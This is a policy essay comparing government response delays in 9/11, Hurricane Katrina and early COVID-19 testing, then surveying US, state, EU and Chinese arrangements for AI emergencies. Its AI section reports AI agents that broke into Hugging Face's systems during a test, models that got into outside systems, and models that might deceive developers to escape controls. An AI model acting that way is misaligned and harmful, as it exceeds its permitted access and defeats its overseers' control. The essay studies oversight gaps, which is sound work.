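Although the case was not about emergency powers, the emergency law also applies to "devices", so the FDA would now find it hard to require EUAs for laboratory-developed tests in a pandemic. A certified laboratory could probably start testing as soon as it had checked its own test. It would still need virus samples, and it might want an EUA for the legal protection.

### The cost of speed

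The FDA relaxed its rules most for antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood. From 16 March 2020, a developer could put one on the market after checking that it worked, notifying the FDA and including certain information with the test. Unlike makers of diagnostic tests, the developer never had to apply for an EUA. The FDA thought antibody tests would mainly help scientists see how far the virus had spread, and it wanted its reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests.

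Within two weeks 37 companies had notified the FDA, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws in 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. (The HHS Office of Inspector General gives 164 as the number of commercial tests on the market.) Some of the tests performed poorly. Others came with false claims that they could diagnose a current infection or that the FDA had approved them. Shuren and Stenzel later partly blamed government officials who had promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy, MedTech Dive reported. When few people have had the virus, many positive results are false, and people who receive them may wrongly think they are immune.

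On 4 May, seven weeks after opening the market, the FDA told commercial makers of antibody tests to apply for an EUA within 10 business days or stop distributing them. It had finished reviewing only 12 antibody tests by then. The National Cancer Institute had begun checking tests in its own laboratories, and by early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute checked lacked adequate performance data. By November 2020 the FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted tests. It eventually removed more than 260 and issued import alerts for nearly 80, but nobody knows how many people relied on a wrong result.

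Shuren and Stenzel called the policy "flawed" and concluded that the FDA should authorise tests before they go on sale. Strong evidence supports this for commercial antibody tests, but the evidence is weaker for diagnostic tests that certified laboratories designed for their own use. Those laboratories had to send the FDA their data within weeks, and the agency could then correct mistakes.

From 16 March, companies could also start selling diagnostic kits before getting an EUA, but few did. One developer that did so said in the inspector general's survey that insurers would not pay for its test until it had an EUA.

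The FDA was also slow to end its relaxed policy for diagnostic tests. In September 2021 it still allowed laboratories and companies to offer 370 COVID-19 tests that it had not reviewed, although by then it had authorised more than 400 tests and sample collection devices. It began phasing the policy out that November. GAO recommended that the FDA decide in advance when it would start and stop such a policy in a future emergency, and HHS agreed.

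Letting everyone apply also meant that weak applications took reviewers' time from better ones. The FDA's microbiology reviewers normally handle about 100 applications for diagnostic tests a year, but from March 2020 they received more than 100 a month for COVID-19 tests alone. One lead reviewer estimated that 80 percent needed revision. The FDA did not start setting priorities until May.

### South Korea

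South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case on 20 January 2020. A week later, South Korean health officials met representatives of more than 20 medical companies and promised quick approval for a good test, according to a Reuters investigation that March. South Korea approved the first company's kit on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's test, and a second company's kit on 12 February. When a large outbreak began in the city of Daegu the following week, South Korea was already using commercial kits.

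By mid-March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, and Reuters put the American total at about 60,000. Per capita, South Korea had tested roughly 30 times as many. The outbreak in Daegu widened the gap somewhat by giving officials thousands of contacts to trace and test, though they could not have tested those contacts without the kits.

South Korea still required companies to get government authorization, and its advantage came from preparation. A MERS outbreak in 2015 had exposed serious weaknesses, and the government responded with 48 reforms, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *South Korea*. One change in the law allowed emergency approval of test kits. The government issued its first alert about the new disease on 3 January 2020. RAND's *Can South Korea Help the World Beat the Next Pandemic?* (2022) quotes a South Korean scholar who thought the early alert gave officials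 "a few precious weeks" to set up a command center and release money for testing.

Shuren and Stenzel studied South Korea's response in a report for the FDA. According to a summary in Discoveries in Health Policy, *FDA Publishes Article, Report on "South Korea's COVID Diagnostics"* (2021), the government had a national testing plan, shared the financial risk with test makers and had new tests validated at central sites. Because of central validation, companies did not need their own patient samples to prove that their tests worked. In the United States, each developer had to find its own samples, and some hesitated to invest in a test for a disease that might disappear.

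The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA and other agencies consider measures such as central validation of tests and contracts with manufacturers before an emergency. It also suggested certifying good laboratories in advance so that they could use their own tests without an emergency use authorization when an outbreak began. The FDA agreed with the recommendations. In 2024, while bird flu was spreading among American dairy cattle, the CDC signed contracts with five commercial laboratory companies to develop and run tests for new threats.

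## What the six cases share and where they differ

In each of the six cases, someone in the government saw fairly early that it had to act. The table shows where the delays occurred. It covers two flights for the air defence case because they went so differently.

| Case | Recognition | Notification | Decision | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and FBI before the attacks | Hours for one officer, though many colleagues missed the point | 595 days | 7 days to open an investigation | 6 days to start a search, which found neither man |
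| Air defence on 11 September | American 11: 10½ minutes. United 93: 4 at most | American 11: 13 minutes. United 93: 35 | American 11: 8 minutes. United 93: not reached | American 11: 7 minutes to take-off. United 93: not reached |
| Katrina: seeing the catastrophe | Short in Louisiana, longer in Washington | Most of about 21 hours | Chertoff never invoked the annex | No order to carry out |
| Katrina: buses for the Superdome | Short | Short | About a day and a half | At least a day |
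| COVID-19: the CDC's kit | Short | Short | Short | 52 days |
| COVID-19: other laboratories | Short | 13 days | 8 days | Weeks more for laboratories without virus samples |

Notification took longest in both 9/11 cases. If commanders had ordered the Otis fighters into the air the moment they heard about American 11, they would have saved eight minutes. A faster decision would not have helped with United 93, because the military had not heard of the hijacking. Delivery took up nearly all of the CDC's 52 days, so faster notification and decisions would have saved little time.

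Bureaucracy did not cause all of the lost time. Rutgers Law Review's *Special Section*, a monograph based on the tapes and logs from 11 September, attributes the FAA's silence about American 77 to the loss of radar and radio contact.

Ranking the rows by length of delay makes little sense. A delay of thirteen minutes was far too long for American 11, but if the CIA had told the FBI about the two men a year late, agents would still have had eight months to look for Hazmi.

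### Seven causes

The most common cause of delay was that the people with the information could not act on it. CIA officers knew about Mihdhar's visa, but finding him inside the United States was the FBI's job. Controllers in Cleveland were following United 93 but did not command any fighters. Public health laboratories knew their test kits had failed but could not change the FDA's rules. The CDC's kit is an exception, because the team that saw it fail the final check could also have stopped the shipment.

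In *Organising for Effective Emergency Management*, a review of crisis research, Boin and 't Hart (2010) argue that the worst barriers to communication are often cultural, such as a lack of trust or established contacts, and that planners mistakenly concentrate on equipment. The cases mostly support them. Katrina destroyed telephone lines, but Marty Bahamonde's account of the broken levee reached the White House that night, and staff there doubted it.

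Several agencies had a plan written for a different event. The hijack protocol is the clearest example, although some officials had imagined something closer to the real attack. According to the 9/11 Commission, FAA analysts listed a suicide hijacking among al Qaeda's options in August 1999, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. NORAD's planners considered an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

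After the 11 September attacks, DHS prepared mainly for terrorism. Moynihan's *The Response to Hurricane Katrina* reports that the department refused New Orleans a grant for flat-bottomed boats that its police and firefighters could use in a flood, because applicants had to show that equipment was relevant to terrorist attacks.

Howitt and Leonard, who also study disaster response, see Katrina mainly as a failure to recognise a new kind of event and improvise. This seems only half right, since officials had rehearsed a very similar flood a year earlier. The evacuation went wrong less because the plan described the wrong disaster than because the city arranged none of the transport it had promised to people without cars. Boin and 't Hart borrow the term "fantasy documents" for plans based on this kind of optimism.

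Officials in Washington lost time waiting for confirmation on the night the levees broke, as did FEMA staff who waited for spoken requests to arrive in writing before acting. Boin and 't Hart call this an "obsession with full information". In their view, refusing to make an urgent decision because the facts are incomplete is an avoidable failure.

But two of the six cases include the opposite mistake, acting before checking. The CDC shipped its kits before it had finished checking them, and NEADS launched fighters after a plane that had already crashed. Officials can often avoid having to choose between delay and haste by starting something that takes few resources while they check. For example, the White House could have looked for buses on Monday night, before it knew whether water was flowing over the levees or through them.

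Sequential approvals slowed the air defence, FEMA's request for military help with supplies, and the Seattle Flu Study. The air defence problem had already come up in 1998, when Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists filled a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters from Langley but would have to ask the president for rules on when to fire, and had no mechanism for doing so. The 9/11 Commission found that the exercise ended without a clear answer. The CDC's kit is again the exception, because the FDA approved it in a day.

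Katrina is the familiar example of the problems that arise when help must be requested. The Red Cross asked FEMA for 300,000 meals for Louisiana on 1 September 2005. According to Moynihan, FEMA cancelled the order, placed it again and delivered the meals on 8 October. Waiting for requests also did harm in intelligence before 11 September. The NSA, which had first picked up the names Khalid and Nawaf, saw its job as answering other agencies' questions and "waited to be asked". The 9/11 Commission thought that a single request would have led the NSA to Hazmi's full name in its own database. The State Department could then have found that he and Mihdhar had obtained US visas in the same city at almost the same time.

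Sending help without waiting for a request can also fail. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, the sociologist Charles Perrow describes how 4,000 trucks hauled 91,000 tons of ice around the country after Katrina, some of it as far as Maine. The effort cost more than $100 million, and most of the ice never reached anyone who needed it. The states' mutual aid compact worked well even though it depends on requests.

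Reliance on one supplier was decisive only in the two COVID-19 cases, where everything depended on the CDC's kit. Katrina shows a weaker version. Moynihan writes that FEMA had filled only 36 of its 55 purchasing posts and relied on large contracts with a few companies. The 9/11 cases do not show this cause, unless one counts the military's dependence on the FAA for news of hijackings. The rescues in New Orleans did not depend on a single supplier. The Coast Guard, the National Guard and teams from other states all pulled people out of the water, so FEMA's weakness mattered less there than it did with the buses. But with several groups at work, rescuers went over some neighbourhoods twice and neglected others.

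The last cause is that no one was sure who decided. When the 9/11 Commission asked who had been in charge of following Mihdhar and his companions, the CIA's head of operations replied that everyone involved was responsible. The chief of the bin Laden unit did not think it was his job to direct the case. On 14 January 2000 he told his superiors that officers were still tracking the men, but the commission found no evidence that anyone was. Even a direct order could be misunderstood. In December 1998 the CIA's director, George Tenet, wrote in a memo on al Qaeda, "We are at war", and asked for every effort from the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. The NSA's director thought the memo was meant for the CIA, and CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

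The same confusion appears in the three competing federal commands after Katrina and in the CDC task force that only passed on updates. It is largely absent from the case of the other laboratories. Lawyers disputed the FDA's authority over their tests, but in February 2020 everyone acted as though the FDA had that authority.

Researchers disagree about whether central control is the solution. Moynihan argues that responders acted on their own because no authority was clearly directing them, and the Select Committee likewise found that lapses in command within and between all three levels of government delayed relief. Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster After 9/11*, thinks central control is the wrong answer for anything so large and varied. He would keep agencies separate and have a small central office make its intentions clear, insist that agencies share information and check that they do.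 Boin and 't Hart are closer to Perrow, warning that merging agencies mostly turns conflicts between organisations into conflicts within one.

Probably only some jobs need a single person or agency in charge. Helicopter crews could rescue people without a common commander, but the evacuation of the Superdome needed one plan, and officials made two. A terrorist's file also needs one person or office responsible for it. Assigning that responsibility, like agreeing on one evacuation plan, did not require a new department.

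### The arithmetic of approval

Simple arithmetic shows how steeply each extra approval reduces wrongful action and increases failure to act. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with polyarchies, where each of several units can go ahead with a project on its own.

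Suppose five offices independently judge every proposed action. Each approves 90 percent of right actions and 20 percent of wrong ones.

| Rule | Right actions that pass | Wrong actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 0.2⁵ = 0.03% |
| Any one may act | 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999% | 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% |

Together, these five offices block about four in ten good proposals, even though none is unusually timid and each approves nine in ten of the good proposals it reviews. For nine in ten good proposals to pass all five, each office would have to approve about 98 percent of them.

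Which rule is better depends on how many alarms are real and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 10 of 100 hijacking reports are true. If all five offices must agree, the government misses about four real hijackings and acts on almost no false reports. If any one office may act, it misses none but acts on about 60 false reports. Catching four more hijackings is worth 60 more false alarms only if missing a real hijacking does at least 15 times as much harm as acting on a false report. The looser rule is therefore easily justified for sending up a fighter to look, but not for shooting, since the government would destroy 60 innocent airliners to stop four hijacked ones.

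Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to rules between these extremes by asking how many members of a committee should have to agree. If approval from any three of the five offices is enough, right actions pass 99 percent of the time and wrong ones only 6 percent. This looks far better than either extreme, but someone has to get the five offices to consider the question together, and on 11 September officials were on three separate conference calls.

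The calculation's weakest assumption is that offices judge independently. Real offices often rely on the same report, and an official who sees four signatures will probably add a fifth. The 59 percent figure is therefore too low an estimate of how often right actions are approved, but the extra signatures also catch fewer mistakes than the table implies. For example, several people passed on the false report about American 11 without correcting it.

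Approvals also take time even when everyone says yes. If five offices each need three hours, they will take fifteen hours in sequence, or three if they work at the same time. Each extra step also makes a warning less likely to arrive. If a warning has to pass through five people, each of whom forwards it 90 percent of the time, it arrives 59 percent of the time.

### What a delay costs

The harm from a delay depends on how the problem grows. On 11 September, a fighter could help only if it reached New York before the crash, so a faster response would have made a difference only if it saved enough time for that. In New Orleans, the harm grew each day that people in the Superdome and on rooftops went without water, food and medicine.

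An epidemic multiplies. If a problem doubles every *d* days, then over a delay of *D* days it grows by a factor of:

2^(D/d)

The CDC's replacement kit came 24 days after the FDA authorised the first one. If infections were doubling every three days, they would have multiplied by 2^(24/3) = 2⁸ = 256 in that time. If they were doubling every five days, they would have multiplied by 2^(24/5) = 2^4.8, or about 28. A problem that doubled once a year would have grown by less than 5 percent in the same 24 days.

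The same procedure can be harmless in one crisis and ruinous in another. The FDA took eight days to change its rules after learning how few laboratories were testing, which would be quick for a federal agency in most circumstances. But infections that double every three days grow more than sixfold in eight days. At that rate, cutting three days from any of the four delays halves the size of the outbreak when the response begins.

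Earlier testing alone would not have prevented a 256-fold rise, or even a 28-fold one. Tests show health officials where the virus is, but to slow its spread they then have to isolate patients, trace their contacts and perhaps close schools and businesses. Some infected people have no symptoms and would not have asked for a test, and most of those who did ask would not have qualified under the CDC's criteria. Travellers would also have kept bringing in new cases.

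A fairer estimate would account for how far testing could have slowed the spread. If early tests, with isolation and tracing, had stretched the doubling time from three days to five, infections would still have grown 28-fold over the 24 days, but there would have been about one-ninth as many at the end. This large benefit depends as much on what officials did with the results as on the test. The formula also overstates growth over long periods, because people change their behaviour and eventually fewer people are left to infect.

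### Too much procedure and too little

One way to sort the failures is to ask whether officials would have done better with one rule fewer or one rule more.

In three of the cases, the response would have gone better with one fewer required step. On United 93, FAA staff thought they needed senior approval before the military could help. During Hurricane Katrina, FEMA waited for requests in writing. In early COVID-19 testing, the FDA's requirement held back other laboratories, though it was not their only obstacle.

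Perrow found the same pattern in smaller incidents after Katrina, writing in his SSRC essay that the failures "involved going by the rules". FEMA turned away volunteer doctors because they had no licence in the state. The air evacuation slowed to a crawl while officials found security screeners and more than 50 air marshals for the flights. Screeners confiscated evacuees' emergency rations because the metal cans might have held explosives. Perrow suspected that morale had collapsed as political appointees replaced experienced managers, and that demoralised staff follow rules to protect their careers. He said he knew of no research to support this, and he wrote in October 2005, largely from press reports.

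The CDC's laboratory needed more procedure: one agreed quality check, a limit on acceptable failures and a review of the design. The Homeland Security Operations Center needed a plan for gathering information about Hurricane Katrina. In the summer of 2001, the agencies responsible for security inside the United States also lacked a plan. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies working overseas had a "playbook" for terrorist threats, but nobody told the domestic agencies to write one.

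In the case of Mihdhar and Hazmi, the CIA had too little procedure and the FBI had too much. The CIA had no working system that made anyone responsible for putting suspects on the watchlist. FBI staff made their agency's problem worse by treating the wall as stricter than it was.

Chertoff's failure to invoke the Catastrophic Incident Annex belongs on neither, because a suitable rule already existed. He needed to know about it, or to have an adviser who did.

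Air traffic control shows how an organisation can excel at its daily work and still fail at a task it rarely performs. Researchers often cite it as a "high reliability organisation", one that runs a dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. According to Boin and 't Hart, such organisations track small errors, keep spare capacity and defer to the people who operate the system. On 11 September controllers could clear the skies safely because they landed aircraft every day. Their agency failed at telling the military about a hijacking, a task it had last performed eight years earlier. This case supports Boin and 't Hart's doubt that the methods of a single, well-drilled organisation carry over easily to a network of agencies that rarely work together.

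### Hindsight, and the cases that went well

Everyone who studies these events knows how they ended. The 9/11 Commission listed ten opportunities that the CIA and FBI missed between January 2000 and August 2001, but investigators could pick them out because they already knew who the hijackers were. Clarke told the commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among threat reports that numbered in the tens of thousands, and probably more.

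A partial check against hindsight is to look for people who wanted the better course at the time. Dwight drafted his message within hours. Cleveland Center offered to call a fighter base. A FEMA official wrote two days before landfall that the agency was already far behind, and the public health laboratories asked for permission to use their own tests. It was therefore at least possible to see what to do without hindsight. But most large organisations have someone who disagrees with any decision, and investigators have little reason to look for the dissenters who turned out to be wrong.

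The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. All six are failures, so they cannot show whether the seven causes are less common when things go well. The cases are also not fully independent, because they come in pairs from three crises in one country, and the government's reaction to the first crisis shaped its response to the second.

Some of these causes were also present in successes. The hijack protocol, with all its approvals, was adequate for the Lufthansa hijacking of 1993. The CDC also supplied the test kits for swine flu in 2009, and those worked. None of these causes is enough to produce a disaster. They leave a government less room for error, and it may not notice until an event moves faster than usual or part of the system breaks.

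The 9/11 Commission also described a success, the alert before the millennium. In December 1999 agencies, even the FBI, shared information freely, and it reached local police and airport managers who normally saw none of it. Perrow credits the White House, noting that President Clinton shared his daily intelligence briefing with up to 25 people and President Bush shared his with six. The commission's explanation is broader and more convincing. People were already nervous about computer failures at the new year, Jordan had just arrested 16 terrorists, and a customs agent had caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. His arrest was the top story on television news for a week. Tenet and Clarke's group also raised the alarm in the summer of 2001, but they had no arrest to point to, and most of what they knew was secret.

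The millennium alert was also only a partial success. Dwight's message about the visa stalled on 5 January 2000, during the weeks when agencies were said to be sharing information well. The chief of the bin Laden unit thought his overworked staff might have suffered a letdown after the alert. Attention from top leaders can speed up a whole government for a few weeks, but it may leave people too tired to handle the next problem.

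The seven causes leave out fatigue and understaffing, which perhaps should be included. Moynihan reports that FEMA had 15 to 20 percent of its posts vacant. He concludes that Katrina did so much damage mainly because of its size, and that good management could only have reduced the losses. The Red Cross mounted an operation 20 times larger than any in its history and still fell short. One study he cites counted more than 500 organisations in the response, and research on networks suggests that coordination gets harder as a network grows. His argument is a fair objection to any account that blames procedure for everything. It applies less well to the delays, since the storm's size does not explain why the White House took until Tuesday to believe that the levees had broken.

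Boin and 't Hart name other responses that went well, including London's to the bombings of July 2005 and New York City's on 11 September. New York's mayor credited the city's earlier exercises, but he had reason to praise his own preparations, and the firefighters' union blamed poor radios for many of its members' deaths. Boin and 't Hart also cite Louisiana's work with its neighbours and the federal government when Hurricane Gustav threatened the coast in 2008. Gustav is a useful comparison with Katrina because the state and most of the agencies were the same, but it did not flood New Orleans and so tested them much less. Boin and 't Hart concede that researchers have not yet compared enough cases rigorously enough to say which arrangements reliably work.

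The best comparison may be of a single procedure used by different groups. American firefighters developed the Incident Command System, a standard way of putting many agencies under one structure. According to Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, it succeeded in forest fires and seemingly failed in Katrina, yet none of the later reviews questioned the basic idea. Fire crews use the system every season, whereas Louisiana brought in consultants to teach it to state officials after the hurricane had struck.

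## Who would respond to an AI emergency, and under what rules

As of December 2026, the United States has no equivalent of the hijack protocol or the National Response Plan for AI emergencies. The Future Society, a non-profit that helps governments prepare for AI crises, notes that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. Officials would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for exports, computer networks and natural disasters. If an AI system caused a blackout, FEMA could send generators through its usual request system, but it would have no authority over the AI system.

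### What companies know and control

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and test the most advanced models and keep records of what the models do. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, and that governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they cannot see. If a model runs only on computers its developer controls, the developer can also act faster than anyone else, because it can withdraw the model from every user at once.

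But developers do not always notice trouble first. In summer 2026, during a test, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. Jen Easterly, who led the federal cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, described the case in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026).

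Cloud companies run many of the data centres that models depend on. They can cut off a customer or turn off machines, but they usually know less than the developer about what a model is doing. The government knows even less. According to The Future Society, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

None of these groups can recall a model once its developer has let the public download it. According to the legal website Lawfare, policymakers may be unable to do anything about a model after it has been openly released.

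### What federal agencies can order

Several federal bodies would have a role in an AI emergency, but few of them can give orders to a developer.

| Body | Role | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Tests models that developers choose to share | Nothing |
| The Commerce Department's export control bureau | Licenses exports of sensitive technology | A developer to get a licence before giving foreigners access to a model, though the legal basis is doubtful |
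| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in DHS | Helps agencies and companies defend their networks | Emergency security measures at civilian federal agencies, but not at companies |
| NSA and other intelligence agencies | Watch for foreign threats and assess what models could do in a cyberattack | Security measures on military and intelligence networks |
| White House | Directs the other bodies | Action by any of them, with wider powers over companies in a declared emergency |

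The president's emergency powers are broad but ill-suited to AI. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, for example, he can restrict business with foreigners. That would not help much if an American company lost control of its own model in an American data centre.

The administration has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 CAISI agreed with several developers to see new models before release, according to the consultancy EY. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access up to 30 days before a release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that the order assigned work to the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and others, with a 60-day deadline. The order did not give the government authority to block a release or, as Axios' *Trump dodges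 AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted, compel companies to share information.

Early access may help officials recognise a dangerous capability sooner, but it does not determine who would act if a model already in use began causing harm.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: the companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee this work. The accord followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had got into outside systems during tests.

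Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties. The reports it calls for go to a company's own board, so the government could still be the last to hear of an emergency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

CISA seems the natural body to collect warnings from companies, but its position is uncertain. Trump nominated a new director only in November 2026. Companies that share information about cyber threats are protected from antitrust claims by a law that needs renewal. In June a long-term renewal was stuck in Congress, partly because of objections to CISA, according to an article carried by ArcaMax.

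### The order to Anthropic

The nearest thing to an emergency shutdown so far came ten days after the voluntary order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Another company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

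Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners", which allowed some organisations that defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

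The delivery delay was very short, because one company could carry out the order by switching off two models. But the order cut off far more people than the department had named, including Americans who wanted to use Mythos for defence. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models. If that was true, the order was a false alarm, and these people lost access needlessly.

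The legal basis for the controls was also weak. Export law covers technology that leaves the country or reaches foreigners. The department had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the court may never settle the question now that the controls are gone.

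Even if the department's reading is correct, export law would be poorly suited to many emergencies. For example, an American could use a model to attack a power grid without any export taking place.

The department did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argued that private, one-off directives leave the public and the rest of the industry unsure what the threat is. Other developers might need to know, since their models could have the same flaw. Without broader safety rules, the department may have no option except such directives.

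*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing and written of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus". The government then acted quickly, but it used a tool that nobody had designed for the job.

### Who must be told, and how soon

Congress has not passed a law on reporting AI incidents, so two states and the European Union have set the main deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the three sets of rules, which all apply to developers of the most advanced models.

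| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, though the code is voluntary |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | The developer identifies a critical safety incident | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident |
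| How long it runs | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for other harms |
| Who is told | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour cases an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
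| Can that body act? | It coordinates disaster response but cannot order a shutdown under this law | It can make rules, and the attorney general can seek fines | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The Future Society counts New York among the places that already require reports, but the state's law does not take effect until January, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's law is in force. In December 2025, Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But Zhang and colleagues point out that the federal government generally cannot override such laws without an act of Congress.

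In Europe, the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary code or in some other way. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early.

All three deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, which would have added several days in the Hugging Face case. That case might not have counted in California, where a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury. California's rules also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The intrusion would more likely have qualified under the European code, as a serious cybersecurity breach.

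The American recipients are also far removed from anyone who could stop a model. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, but a fine punishes a company only afterwards. A federal agency with useful powers might learn of an incident only if the state passed the report on. The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three, but it can open talks with a company before ordering anything, and it may be slow to use a power it has never tested on a widely used model.

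### China's plan

China has done more to make AI part of its ordinary emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

The detail is in guidelines from a national standards committee, TC260, which issued a draft in December 2024 and the final text in September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories, including cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. They also set out four phases:

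- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction.

These phases come from China's existing law on natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. In the first two, AI service providers should prepare for emergencies and monitor their models' inputs and outputs, preferably with automatic tools. When an incident occurs, they should act quickly, and afterwards they should assess how well they responded.

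The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That overstates what China has, which is an entry on a list and a set of guidelines for companies. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, judge that preparedness measures "remain underdeveloped" and that existing rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. There is no public account of Chinese authorities using the plan or the guidelines in a real AI emergency, so it is hard to say how well they would work.

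China's approach still has one clear advantage. Officials would start with a system that already assigns responsibilities and can mobilise resources, and they would not first have to argue about whether it covered AI.

### A shutdown power and a federal office

Most American proposals depend on Congress. In mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. Three senators from both parties were then negotiating a safety bill. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported another proposal on 18 November. The bill would also strengthen coordination between CISA and technology companies. A review board could explain an emergency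 afterwards, as the 9/11 Commission did, but it would presumably not run the response. By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, deals most directly with an emergency. If an AI system threatened a catastrophe, DHS could consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and then order the system's developer to act at once, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely, and ignoring an order would cost them up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

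The bill would give one department, DHS, a clear power, which present law does not. But developers would have 15 days to report an incident, so DHS might not learn of one for two weeks. The duty to consult could also delay an order if one of the two officials was hard to reach. Congress could avoid that delay by letting DHS order a temporary pause first and consult within a day. A permanent shutdown should still require consultation first, because it is a bigger step.

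Shutting down a model can do harm too, because hospitals, utilities and government offices may depend on it. A developer that can switch a model off for everyone also gives hackers, or a future government, a way to do the same. The bill covers only companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

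The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill from July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have to report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Most of the triggers do not require harm, so a case like Hugging Face would be more likely to count than under California's law. Reports would be due within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, objects that the government could act only on very large events. Officials could therefore watch a problem grow without being able to stop it.

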